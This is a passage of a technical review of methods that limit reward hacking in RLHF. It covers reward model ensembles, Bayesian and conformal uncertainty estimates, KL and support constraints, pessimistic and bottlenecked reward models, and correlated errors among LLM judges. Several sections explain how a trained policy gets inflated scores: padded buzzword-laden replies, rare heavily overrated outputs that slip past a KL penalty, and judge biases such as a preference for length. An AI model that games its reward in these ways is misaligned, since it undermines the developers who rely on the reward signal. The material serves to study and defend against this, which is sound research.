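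Even such similar heads disagree usefully. If the shared network is fixed, each head is a list of weights on the network's features. Training moves the heads towards the same value in each direction that the comparisons cover, but leaves each head at its random starting value in the other directions. The heads therefore differ mostly where data are missing, which is where a warning is useful. But like the samples from Brown and colleagues' posterior, they cannot differ about anything that the shared features leave out.

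Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge Gleave and Irving's finding that disagreement tracked error only weakly. They suggest that their more varied prompts explain their better result, but they did not test this explanation. They also found that three heads might be the best number, since more heads could add noise without adding useful diversity.

Weight averaging merges the ensemble's members into a single network. A developer fine-tunes several copies of a pretrained model, averages each weight across the copies, and keeps the resulting network. If the reward were a weighted sum of fixed features, this would give exactly the mean of the members' scores. For a large network it only approximates the mean, and it works because the weights of fine-tuned copies of one model stay close to each other. Networks with different pretraining seeds usually arrange their internal units differently, so averaging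 their weights would not work. The method therefore cannot use variety in pretraining seeds, the kind that helped most in Google's experiments.

In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed averaging reward models into one. Hahami and colleagues describe this as giving up the distributional signal in exchange for robustness. In the earlier example, where three models scored response B at 0.2, 1.3 and 4.5, an averaged model would return about 2.0, the same as for response A, on which the members agreed. Averaging can cancel errors peculiar to one member, but it also removes the disagreement that a cautious rule would subtract from the score.

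### A Bayesian linear head

A linear head can also produce an uncertainty without any ensemble. The reward is $\theta^\top z$, where $z$ is the list of features that the network computes for a prompt and response, and $\theta$ is the list of weights. Before training, each weight has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. After training, the posterior for $\theta$ is approximately normal around the best-fitting weights. Its spread depends on a matrix much like the one in Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic score:

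$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

Here $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses in comparison $i$. The uncertainty $u$ is large when a response's features lie in directions in which the preferred and rejected responses rarely differed.

Suppose the features are accuracy and humour, and $\lambda = 1$. In 99 comparisons the responses differ by one unit of accuracy, and in 3 they differ by one unit of humour. $H$ then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with one unit of accuracy has an uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1, and a response with one unit of humour has 0.5. If training pushes the policy to write responses with six units of humour, their uncertainty rises to 3. The head assigns the jokes high uncertainty because few comparisons involved humour, whether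 or not the jokes are good.

Computing $u$ takes one run of the network and one multiplication by a $d\times d$ matrix. The formula has two weaknesses, however.

The full approximation multiplies each comparison by a weight that is largest when the two scores are close. *RewardUQ* leaves this weight out, as Das and colleagues did earlier, which avoids recomputing $H$ whenever $\theta$ changes. The weight is at most 0.25, so leaving it out at least halves the uncertainty wherever the data outweigh the prior. A multiplier on $u$ can correct the overall scale.

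The other weakness is the offset problem that Zhu and colleagues addressed with a reference vector. This formula lacks such a vector, so its uncertainty stays high for any feature that always has the same value in both responses, such as one that depends only on the prompt. With $\lambda = 0.01$, one such feature of size 1 gives every response an uncertainty of at least 10.

### Reward models that output a distribution

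Other designs replace the single score with a distribution and train the network to predict its width. According to *RewardUQ*, the models of Lou and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues (both 2025) output a mean and a variance for each response. The reward is then itself random, and the chance that a labeller prefers the first response is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\sigma(\mu_1-\mu_2+\varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\;s_1^2+s_2^2),$$

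where $\mu$ and $s^2$ are the predicted means and variances. A larger variance pulls the probability towards one half. Lou and colleagues use the uncertainty to penalize or discard samples, and Sun and colleagues use it to penalize the policy.

A comparison contains little information about the variance. A reward gap of 1.2 with no variance and a gap of 2.4 with a combined variance of 7.6 both give the higher-scoring response about a 77% chance of being preferred. To tell these cases apart, the training data must include comparisons of similar responses against several different alternatives. The variance also measures aleatoric uncertainty, so it need not grow on unfamiliar text.

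Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, avoids both the normal distribution and the comparisons. His data contain absolute ratings of single responses for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, 19 in all. For each quality he trains 19 predictors, one for the 5% quantile, one for the 10% quantile and so on up to 95%. The 5% quantile is the value that the rating falls below 5% of the time. Each predictor minimizes the pinball loss,

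$$\rho_\tau(e)=\tau\max(0,e)+(1-\tau)\max(0,-e),$$

where $e$ is the rating minus the prediction. At $\tau=0.9$, predicting one point too low costs 0.9 and predicting one point too high costs 0.1, so the best prediction is one that 90% of ratings fall below.

A small network then weights the 19 qualities according to the prompt and adds their weighted quantiles at each level. Adding quantiles does not produce a mixture, although Dorka describes the result as a mixture that can have several peaks. If every rater gives a response 0 for one quality and 1 for another, and the two have equal weights, all the combined quantiles are 0.5, so the result does not show the disagreement between the two qualities.

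The predictors are added on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model. On RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs of responses in which the better one is known, the frozen model scored 83.6 alone and 91.2 with the quantile predictors. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts a single value for each quality, scored 90.8, so most of the gain came from the rating data rather than the distributions.

Dorka also trained two policies, one on the average of the distribution and one on the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$, which penalizes low values heavily. For each prompt, the second objective ranks responses in the same order as the pessimistic effective reward with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. The second policy's responses had higher 5% to 25% quantiles than the first's and about the same average. But the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the experiment shows only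 that the policy optimized what it was trained on. Independent raters would have to confirm that it gives fewer bad answers.

### Conformal intervals and an outlier scored 20

The most elaborate design, UARM (uncertainty-aware reward modelling), dates from June 2026. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, developed it for a popular training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each one the advantage

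$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the response's own reward, $\mu$ is the average reward in its group, and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely.

One badly overrated response can distort the advantages of its whole group. In Pan and colleagues' example, a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise and useful reply scores 8.0. A long reply with bold type and repeated buzzwords scores 20.0 and raises the group's mean to 9.0, so the good reply gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66. The other two replies must average 4, so without the outlier the mean would be 5.3 and the good reply's advantage would be positive.

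UARM measures how far to trust each score in three steps.

1. The reward model learns evenly spaced quantiles of the human rating by the pinball loss, and the median serves as the reward. With 20 bands between neighbouring quantiles, each band should contain 5% of the ratings.
2. For each response in a held-out calibration set, the method counts how many neighbouring bands it needs, always taking the narrowest run, before the run contains the actual rating. It then picks a count $\hat m$ large enough for 90% of the calibration set. With 999 responses, this is the 900th smallest count.
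3. For a new response, the narrowest run of $\hat m$ bands is the prediction interval. A wide interval marks an unreliable score.

The adjustment in the second step is called conformal prediction. If the model's quantiles are too close together, ratings often fall outside the middle bands, which makes $\hat m$ larger and widens the intervals.

During training, UARM turns each interval's width into a noise variance $n_i$ and subtracts the average noise from the variance of the group's rewards, which leaves the signal variance $S$. The advantage becomes

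$$\tilde A_i=\frac{S}{S+n_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sqrt S}.$$

The first factor is close to 1 for a response with a narrow interval and close to 0 for one with a very wide interval.

This repair is partial because $\mu$ is still the ordinary mean of the group. In the example, the variance of the four scores is about 44. If the outlier's noise variance is 100 and the others' is 1, the average noise variance is 25.75 and $S$ is about 18. The outlier's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, but the good reply's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, and the outlier is still the only reply that training makes more likely. A mean that also gave less weight to uncertain scores would address this.

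Pan and colleagues also appear to convert width to noise incorrectly. A 90% interval of a normal distribution is $2\times1.645$ standard deviations wide, but they divide the full width by 1.645, which makes the noise variance four times too large. When the average noise exceeds the group's variance, $S$ and all the advantages drop to almost zero, so the policy learns almost nothing from that group.

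### How far the conformal guarantee reaches

Pan and colleagues prove that the interval contains the rating at least 90% of the time if the calibration responses and the new response are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. This guarantee holds even if the quantile model is poor.

The assumption fails in the method's intended use, because the calibration responses come from the same source as the reward model's training data, while the new responses come from a policy that changes at every step. An interval calibrated on text similar to the training data can be too narrow for responses the data does not cover, where Dai and colleagues found reward models least reliable. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift may make the method less reliable, and they leave calibration during training for future work.

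Even without distribution shift, the intervals are less reliable for a response chosen because it scored highest. With a 90% coverage guarantee, about six of 64 responses to a prompt can have true ratings outside their intervals. A system that returns the highest-scoring response will pick the overrated ones among these more often than chance.

A second theorem covers individual responses instead of the average, but it holds only in the limit of unlimited calibration data. Even then, it allows failures on a set of responses whose probability under the calibration distribution approaches zero, and optimization can concentrate on these rare responses. The theorem also requires the distribution of ratings to have a single peak, which excludes the divided opinions that motivated Dorka's model.

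The interval covers the rating that a person or model would give, so it widens when raters disagree. UARM therefore also gives less weight to responses that divide raters, even when the reward model predicts the division accurately.

The experiments test only the uncertainty estimates. For each method, Pan and colleagues took the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured the share of variance in the ratings that the predicted scores explained ($R^2$, shown in the table).

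| Method | HelpSteer (helpfulness) | UltraFeedback (overall quality) | PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best other method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM ranked first on all three datasets, and the ordinary ensemble did little better than random choice. UARM's lead over the best rival is small, and each method picks its own half, so the rows cover different responses. The abstract claims less reward hacking, but the paper reports no reinforcement learning run and lists such tests as future work in its closing section.

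### Comparing the estimates

Most of these papers test one method on one set-up. *RewardUQ*, from February 2026, instead compares four families on the same data:

- twenty small neural-network heads on a frozen language model
- eight low-rank adapters
- a model trained by direct alignment, with 20 random selections of its final features switched off in turn to produce 20 scores
- a Bayesian linear head.

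Each method gives a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, and the interval for a response is $r\pm\beta u$. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The desired result is many confident predictions that are right and few that are wrong. If $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ are the confident ones among them, the ranking score is

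$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F}-\frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}.$$

For example, suppose two models are each right on 700 of 1,000 comparisons. The first is confident on 420 of its right answers and 90 of its wrong ones, and scores 0.35. The second is confident on every answer and scores 0.24. A model that is never confident scores 0.

The comparison also measures calibration using the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the predicted probability and the share that came true. If 200 of 1,000 predictions average 0.8 but come true 70% of the time, they add 0.02 to the error. For intervals, *RewardUQ* counts an error only when the observed frequency lies outside the bounds. An interval from 0 to 1 always passes this test but is useless, so calibration has to be read together with the ranking score.

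The methods were trained on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and tested on RewardBench. The starting models were Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and versions of them already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and the dropout method were used only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the resources they required.

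No method won consistently: the Bayesian linear head ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the small neural heads on one of the three datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Heads on a frozen network did well if the network had already been trained as a reward model, but did worse than adapters and dropout if it was a general language model. Most earlier studies had started from general models, so *RewardUQ* concludes that they could have gotten better results. Larger models also scored higher, but with shrinking gains. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, since confident errors fell more slowly than confident successes grew.

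The methods differed little in calibration. In the two model sizes that *RewardUQ* examines closely, prediction errors stayed below 0.1 and interval errors below 0.01. Good calibration had not helped Gleave and Irving's ensemble identify its own errors. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* describes a similar problem in choosing among a model's reasoning attempts, where well-calibrated confidence scores often fail to separate right from wrong attempts at the same question.

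Hahami and colleagues attribute part of any miscalibration to the labels, which are the same whether the labeller is 51% or 99% sure. They recommend recording the labeller's confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the one the labeller stated.

Preferring starting models that have already seen millions of comparisons has a drawback that the ranking score does not measure. A Bayesian head treats the network's features as given, so its uncertainty leaves out any bias they absorbed from those comparisons, much as an ensemble's disagreement leaves out errors its members share. *RewardUQ* also leaves out reinforcement learning, to separate the quality of the estimates from the effects of the training algorithm. RewardBench consists of fixed pairs, so a high rank there does not show that an uncertainty estimate will rise when a policy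 starts to exploit the reward model.

### Choosing which labels to buy

Uncertainty can also guide which labels to collect, though the early tests by Christiano and colleagues and by Gleave and Irving gave mixed results at best. *RewardUQ* cites more recent work by Dwaracherla, Melo, Das and their colleagues (2024 and 2025) for gains in label efficiency. These groups put small heads or Bayesian linear heads on a pretrained network, and the heads take little enough compute to update after every batch of labels. With the unweighted formula, $H$ does not depend on the answer, so a developer can compute how a label will change the uncertainty before collecting it. In the example with accuracy and humour, one more comparison about accuracy would lower the uncertainty there from 0.1 to 0.0995, and one about humour would lower it from 0.5 to 0.447. The ranking score in *RewardUQ* was designed partly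 for choosing labels, but the paper trains every method on complete datasets, so it does not test whether a higher-ranked estimate leads to better choices.

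## Cautious training that limits how far the policy moves

Cautious training can also restrict the policy directly, with one reward model and no estimate of its errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists tighter KL budgets, bounds on the reward and early stopping among such measures. They have an advantage over ensembles because limiting the policy also limits how much it can exploit errors that every ensemble member would share.

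The KL penalty is the most common way to limit how far the policy moves, but it does not account for where the reward model is wrong. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* argues that the penalty is therefore too weak for some policies and too strong for good policies that are far from the data. Dai and colleagues add that this also makes its strength hard to set.

### Rare answers with enormous errors

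*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that under some conditions a KL penalty gives no protection. The proxy reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. Whether this happens depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare among the starting model's responses. The error has a heavy tail if $\Pr(X>t)$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. A tail of $1/t^3$ is heavy, while normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

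With a heavy tail, a policy can exploit the errors almost for free. Choose a high threshold $t$, and let the policy give responses with errors above $t$ with probability $c/t$, and otherwise answer like the starting model. The average error rises by about $c$ or more, whatever the threshold. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X>t)},$$

which goes to zero as $t$ grows, because for a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$. The table works this out for $c = 10$ and two invented tails.

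| Threshold $t$ | Chance that the policy exceeds it | KL if $\Pr(X>t)=1/t^3$ | KL if $\Pr(X>t)=e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the middle row with the heavy tail, the policy behaves like the starting model 999 times in 1,000, so its true reward hardly changes. Once in 1,000 times, it produces an output that the reward model overrates by more than 10,000. This raises the average proxy reward by about 15, while a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 subtracts only 0.002. By contrast, raising the average error by 10 with the light tail requires a KL divergence of at least about 7.6.

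An ensemble would not necessarily prevent this. If five reward models made independent errors with the $1/t^3$ tail, the smallest error would exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^{15}$, which is still a heavy tail. A policy could raise its average worst-case score by 10, at a divergence of 0.13, by occasionally choosing outputs on which all five errors exceed 10,000.

### The light-tailed case and its assumptions

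Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error $X$ and the true reward $V$ are independent, both have light tails and $V$ has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without bound. The best policy under a penalty of weight $\lambda$ multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{U/\lambda} = e^{V/\lambda}e^{X/\lambda}$. Because $X$ and $V$ are independent, the true reward changes exactly as it would if there were no error. If both are standard normal, the true reward rises by $1/\lambda$ at a divergence of $1/\lambda^2$, so a weight of 0.5 gives a gain of 2 and a weight of 0.1 a gain of 10.

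The two results need different assumptions. The bad one requires only a heavy tail with a finite mean and a reward that depends on the finished text, which is true in RLHF. It shows that a harmful policy exists, not that training would find it. The good one requires independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate. They give an example in which the error is zero on average for every level of true reward. The true reward is standard normal, and the proxy is noisy only for responses whose true reward lies between −1 and 1. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from that mediocre middle, so selecting on the proxy never gets the true reward much past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the selection favours the top of the interval.)

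To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from Meta's chat model Llama 2. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. A policy that gave the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, at a divergence of 13.35. The divergence is so large because Llama 2 would almost never have written that sequence.

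The scores are therefore probably light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs. So heavy tails probably don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between a response's error and its true quality, since responses with large errors may have features that people dislike. They expect that future sources of reward could still have heavy-tailed errors. Clipping the reward to a fixed range would prevent the catastrophe, but a stock-trading agent trained on clipped profits would have no incentive to keep a loss from growing past the limit.

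### Caps and other measures of distance

A cap can also apply to each part of a reward separately. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz and colleagues studied rewards that add up several components. Dai and colleagues describe the method as minimizing KL divergence while keeping the policy from passing the point where each reward model stops being useful. Suppose a helpfulness score tracks people's judgement up to 3 and a conciseness score up to 2. A policy trained on the sum could reach 8 by answering in one word, scoring 1 for helpfulness and 7 for conciseness. With caps at 3 and 2, the total cannot pass 5, and reaching 5 requires a helpfulness score of at least 3.

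The developer has to find the caps by measuring true reward, or a stand-in for it, at different levels of each component's score. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the right caps shift when the components are correlated, so measuring each component alone is not enough. Dai and colleagues object that the method, like the KL penalty, keeps the policy near the starting model.

According to Kwa and colleagues, *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows that a KL penalty on the policy's choice of actions can be ineffective, and instead penalizes changes in the occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state. For example, a robot might take 1,000 steps per run and pass a junction early on, where the starting policy turns towards the lava one time in 100. If the trained policy always turns that way, the divergence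 is 4.6 at that step but under 0.005 when averaged over the run. The occupancy measure changes almost completely, because the robot now spends nearly all of each run in the lava.

Changing the compared quantity does not remove the problem with heavy tails, since the proof of Kwa and colleagues also covers KL divergence between occupancy measures. Changing the divergence can help. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared ratio of the two policies' probabilities and subtracts 1. An inequality due to Cauchy and Schwarz limits the gain from errors to

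$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[X] \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(X)}.$$

For the $1/t^3$ tail, the variance is 0.75, so raising the average error by 10 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 133, at any threshold. This limit, too, would fail if the errors had infinite variance. Huang and colleagues (2024) based χPO, a direct alignment method, on this divergence.

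### Staying where the reward model has data

Behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO), from Dai and colleagues, limits the policy relative to the reward model's training data instead of the starting model. Their network has one output layer for the score and another that predicts the next token in the preference data. A token $a$ is supported after the text $s$ if its predicted probability $b(a\mid s)$ is above zero. A neural network almost never outputs exactly zero, so an implementation needs a small cutoff.

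BSPO then changes the estimated value of each possible next token:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } b(a\mid s)>0,\\[2pt] r_{\min}/(1-\gamma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the text with the new token added, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a lowest reward of −1, every unsupported token has a value of −10, even if the reward model would have given the resulting response a very high score. Dai and colleagues prove that the policy ends up choosing only supported tokens, and that the values of those tokens are then the same as in ordinary training. The method doesn't penalize the policy for moving any distance within the supported tokens. A variance penalty, by contrast, also lowers the scores of familiar responses if the ensemble members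 disagree about them.

The paper reports that BSPO prevented overoptimization better than its baselines and found better policies within the supported region. But the boundary only excludes unfamiliar text. The proxy still preferred the worse response in about a quarter of supported comparisons. Support is also judged one token at a time, so a long response can be unlike anything in the data even if each step is familiar. The lists that spread through Google's assistant replies would probably count as supported, since the preference data already contained some lists.

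### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, from the University of Illinois, leaves the policy free and alters the reward model. Its method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats a simple step. It draws several responses to a prompt, picks the one with the highest score, and lowers that score relative to a reference policy's responses. At the same time it keeps fitting the human comparisons. The objective is

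$$\min_r\; \Big(V_r\big(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(r)\big)-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\beta\,L(r),$$

where $V_r$ is the average score under reward model $r$, $L(r)$ is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss summed over the comparisons, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the data resist the lowering.

In the full problem, the policy is trained to raise its score under the reward model $r$, while $r$ is trained to lower that score. Adversarial training of this kind is often unstable. Among best-of-$n$ policies, however, the one that selects with $r$ itself always has the highest average score under $r$, so the policy needs no separate training and only the minimization over $r$ remains.

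A case with one prompt shows how the pessimism depends on the data. Suppose best-of-n always picks a certain response, which labellers compared with the reference response $m$ times and preferred in a fraction $w$ of them. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$\sigma(\text{score gap}) = w-\frac{1}{\beta m}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, if a response won 80% of its comparisons, the reward model predicts a win rate of 79% after 100 comparisons but only 60% after five. If a response has no comparisons, nothing holds its score up, so the score falls until best-of-n picks another response. Responses with less data therefore get lower scores, as they would with a lower confidence bound, but without an ensemble.

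On the Reddit summaries, best-of-n beat the human-written summary 32.0% of the time with the original reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. A policy trained by PPO with no KL penalty moved far from the data, but its results were generally comparable to or better than those of three direct alignment methods, DPO, RPO and χPO. On a dataset of film reviews with a known true reward, it scored significantly higher than the baselines. In theory, if the true reward is among the candidates, best-of-n with the pessimistic reward does about as well as best-of-n with any other reward whose choices the data cover.

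### Squeezing the reward model through a bottleneck

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) combine a more selective reward model, InfoRM, with a penalty on distance measured in that model's features. They want this distance to grow when a response becomes strange in ways that matter for preferences, not when only its wording changes.

InfoRM compresses each response into a short random vector $s$ of 128 or 256 numbers, and a small network computes the score from that vector alone. Training maximizes

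$$\log\sigma\big(g(s^+)-g(s^-)\big)-\eta\sum_{y\in\{y^+,\,y^-\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

where $g$ is the scoring network and $\eta$ the price of information. The reward model describes each of the numbers by a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\tau$, and each one costs $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\tau^2-1-\ln\tau^2)$. A number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 costs nothing and contains no information about the response. One with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 costs about 2.3, or 0.23 after multiplication by a typical $\eta$ of 0.1, so it is worth having only if it improves the prediction of labellers' choices by more than that.

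The bottleneck removes features that do not help to predict the labels. A feature that labellers mildly favour, such as length, does help, so it is unclear why the bottleneck would remove it. Yet policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter responses than those trained with a standard reward model. InfoRM was also more accurate than the standard model on unfamiliar benchmarks, scoring 68.7% against 64.9% on RewardBench with Llama 2, and about as accurate on held-out data similar to the training data.

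Miao and colleagues then measured how far each response lies from the starting model's responses, using the Mahalanobis distance

$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(s-\mu_0)},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's vectors. The covariance sets the scale. If one feature normally varies by 2 and another by 0.5, a shift of 2 counts as a distance of 1 along the first and 4 along the second. GPT-4 flagged responses that were repetitive, overcautious or off the subject. These lay much further out than other responses, across four language models and 15 datasets. In a standard reward model's features, outliers did not reliably match the flagged responses.

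The training reward is the score minus $\gamma D(s)$, where $D(s)$ is the distance, and $\gamma = 0.1$ worked best. The distance also helps detect reward hacking. If the starting model's vectors are roughly normally distributed, a chi-squared test gives the probability of a distance at least that large, and the share of responses with a probability below 1% indicates how much reward hacking is occurring. A policy trained on an ordinary reward model and stopped when this share rose was better than one trained with a KL penalty.

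### Why distance can amount to pessimism

Miao and colleagues argue that their penalty is equivalent to pessimism about a linear reward. They start from nearly the same pessimistic score as Zhu and colleagues, which is the lowest reward a response gets under any plausible weights. For a response with feature vector $h$, this score is the best estimate of the reward minus a multiple of $\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}$, where $\Sigma$ is the sum of $(h_i^+-h_i^-)(h_i^+-h_i^-)^\top$ over the comparisons.

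The remaining step is to replace the comparisons with the starting model's responses. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the starting model and the features have mean zero, the cross terms in $\Sigma$ average to zero, so $\Sigma$ is about twice the corresponding matrix for single responses. Centring the penalty on the starting model's mean then gives a multiple of $D$.

The argument explains why a distance can work as an uncertainty estimate, but the two are not strictly equivalent. InfoRM's scoring network is nonlinear. The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so they are not independent, and features that vary mainly between prompts look better tested than they are. The comparisons came from Anthropic's preference data, while the starting models were trained on a separate set of conversations. The theoretical uncertainty also shrinks as comparisons accumulate,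 but a distance scaled by a covariance does not, so the developer has to adjust $\gamma$ by hand.

### Against the ensembles

Miao and colleagues also compared their method with the mean, worst-case and variance-penalty rules. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM with the distance penalty won and lost for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The rest were ties.

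| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts: won / lost | Harmlessness prompts: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 71.2 / 6.9 | 42.1 / 18.8 |
| Ensemble, mean | 38.1 / 20.8 | 56.3 / 9.3 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 37.8 / 20.9 | 55.7 / 10.7 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 39.3 / 20.1 | 58.1 / 8.4 |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |

The last row is the cleanest test of the distance penalty, because both sides use the same kind of reward model. The distance penalty won clearly on helpfulness and narrowly on harmlessness. Most of the advantage on harmlessness came from limiting the policy at all. Without any limit, InfoRM lost on harmlessness to the standard model with a KL penalty, winning 25.1% of comparisons and losing 27.3%. With Qwen 2.5, it won 29.7% and lost 37.8%.

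The comparison with ensembles was less fair. The ensemble runs apparently had no KL penalty, since the paper labels the runs that used one and they lack that label. Ensembles were the stronger baseline on helpfulness and the KL penalty was stronger on harmlessness, so the natural baseline would have combined them, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* had done with a small KL weight. The experiment also had no gold reward model. GPT-4 both judged the responses and defined what counted as reward hacking, so any bias it had could favour the same method on both measures.

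More cautious ensemble rules again gave no consistent benefit. The worst-case rule was the hardest ensemble to beat with Llama 2, but the mean was the hardest with Mistral and Qwen. On helpfulness prompts with Mistral, InfoRM with the distance penalty won 47.5% of comparisons against the mean and 61.9% against the worst case.

PET's main comparisons don't settle whether ensembles work better than support or distance limits, because DPO, RPO and χPO are all direct alignment methods. BSPO used a gold model to test which responses the proxy scores correctly, so the test can't detect biases that the two models share. A fairer test would train a varied ensemble and a support or distance limit on the same preference comparisons, tune them equally, add a KL penalty where it helps, and have people judge the results.

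## Uncertainty when the reward comes from a judge, a rubric or a test program (2025 to 2026)

Much current training takes its scores from a language-model judge, a rubric or a test program instead of a reward model fitted to human comparisons. A judge reads a response and writes a verdict, usually after some reasoning. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied this to tasks without a checkable answer. A test program runs the code in a response, or compares the response's final answer with a stored one, and returns pass or fail.

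People write a rubric's criteria and can read and edit them. But OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that rubrics are calibrated against far fewer human preferences than a reward model learns from.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon,$$

where $B$ is the judge's bias, such as a liking for long replies, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Asking the same judge again reveals only the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the bias adds 0.5 to long replies, averaging 16 verdicts cuts the noise to 0.25 and leaves the bias at 0.5. The judge then looks consistent, and a policy still earns extra reward for length. A panel of different models can average out biases that belong to one model, but not those that the models share.

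### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from 2024 and 2025, drawn from seven families, whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula that Afrin and Shihab used for their panels, nine such judges carry as much information as 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges at the same correlation would never raise that figure above about 2.6.

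The panel got 72.0% of 1,000 items right, and its best member got 71.8%. In a simulation, a panel of nine independent judges with the same error rates got about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even with access to the right answers.

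All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. A penalty for disagreement would not have affected any of them. Some of these answers may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included items that people disagreed on, but differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

Newer models make fewer errors, but they have more of those errors in common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels of judges on 400 pairs from RewardBench. The three frontier judges in the table are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

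| Panel | Mean accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three frontier models | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Using judges from different companies helped little, since frontier judges from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found higher correlations among models from one developer, and also among more accurate models. Mixing frontier and small models added the most independent information, because errors in the two groups had a correlation of only 0.07. On RewardBench, however, a majority vote of three accurate judges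 beat that of a more varied panel of eleven. The mixed panel came first on a set of safety comparisons, with 71.3%.

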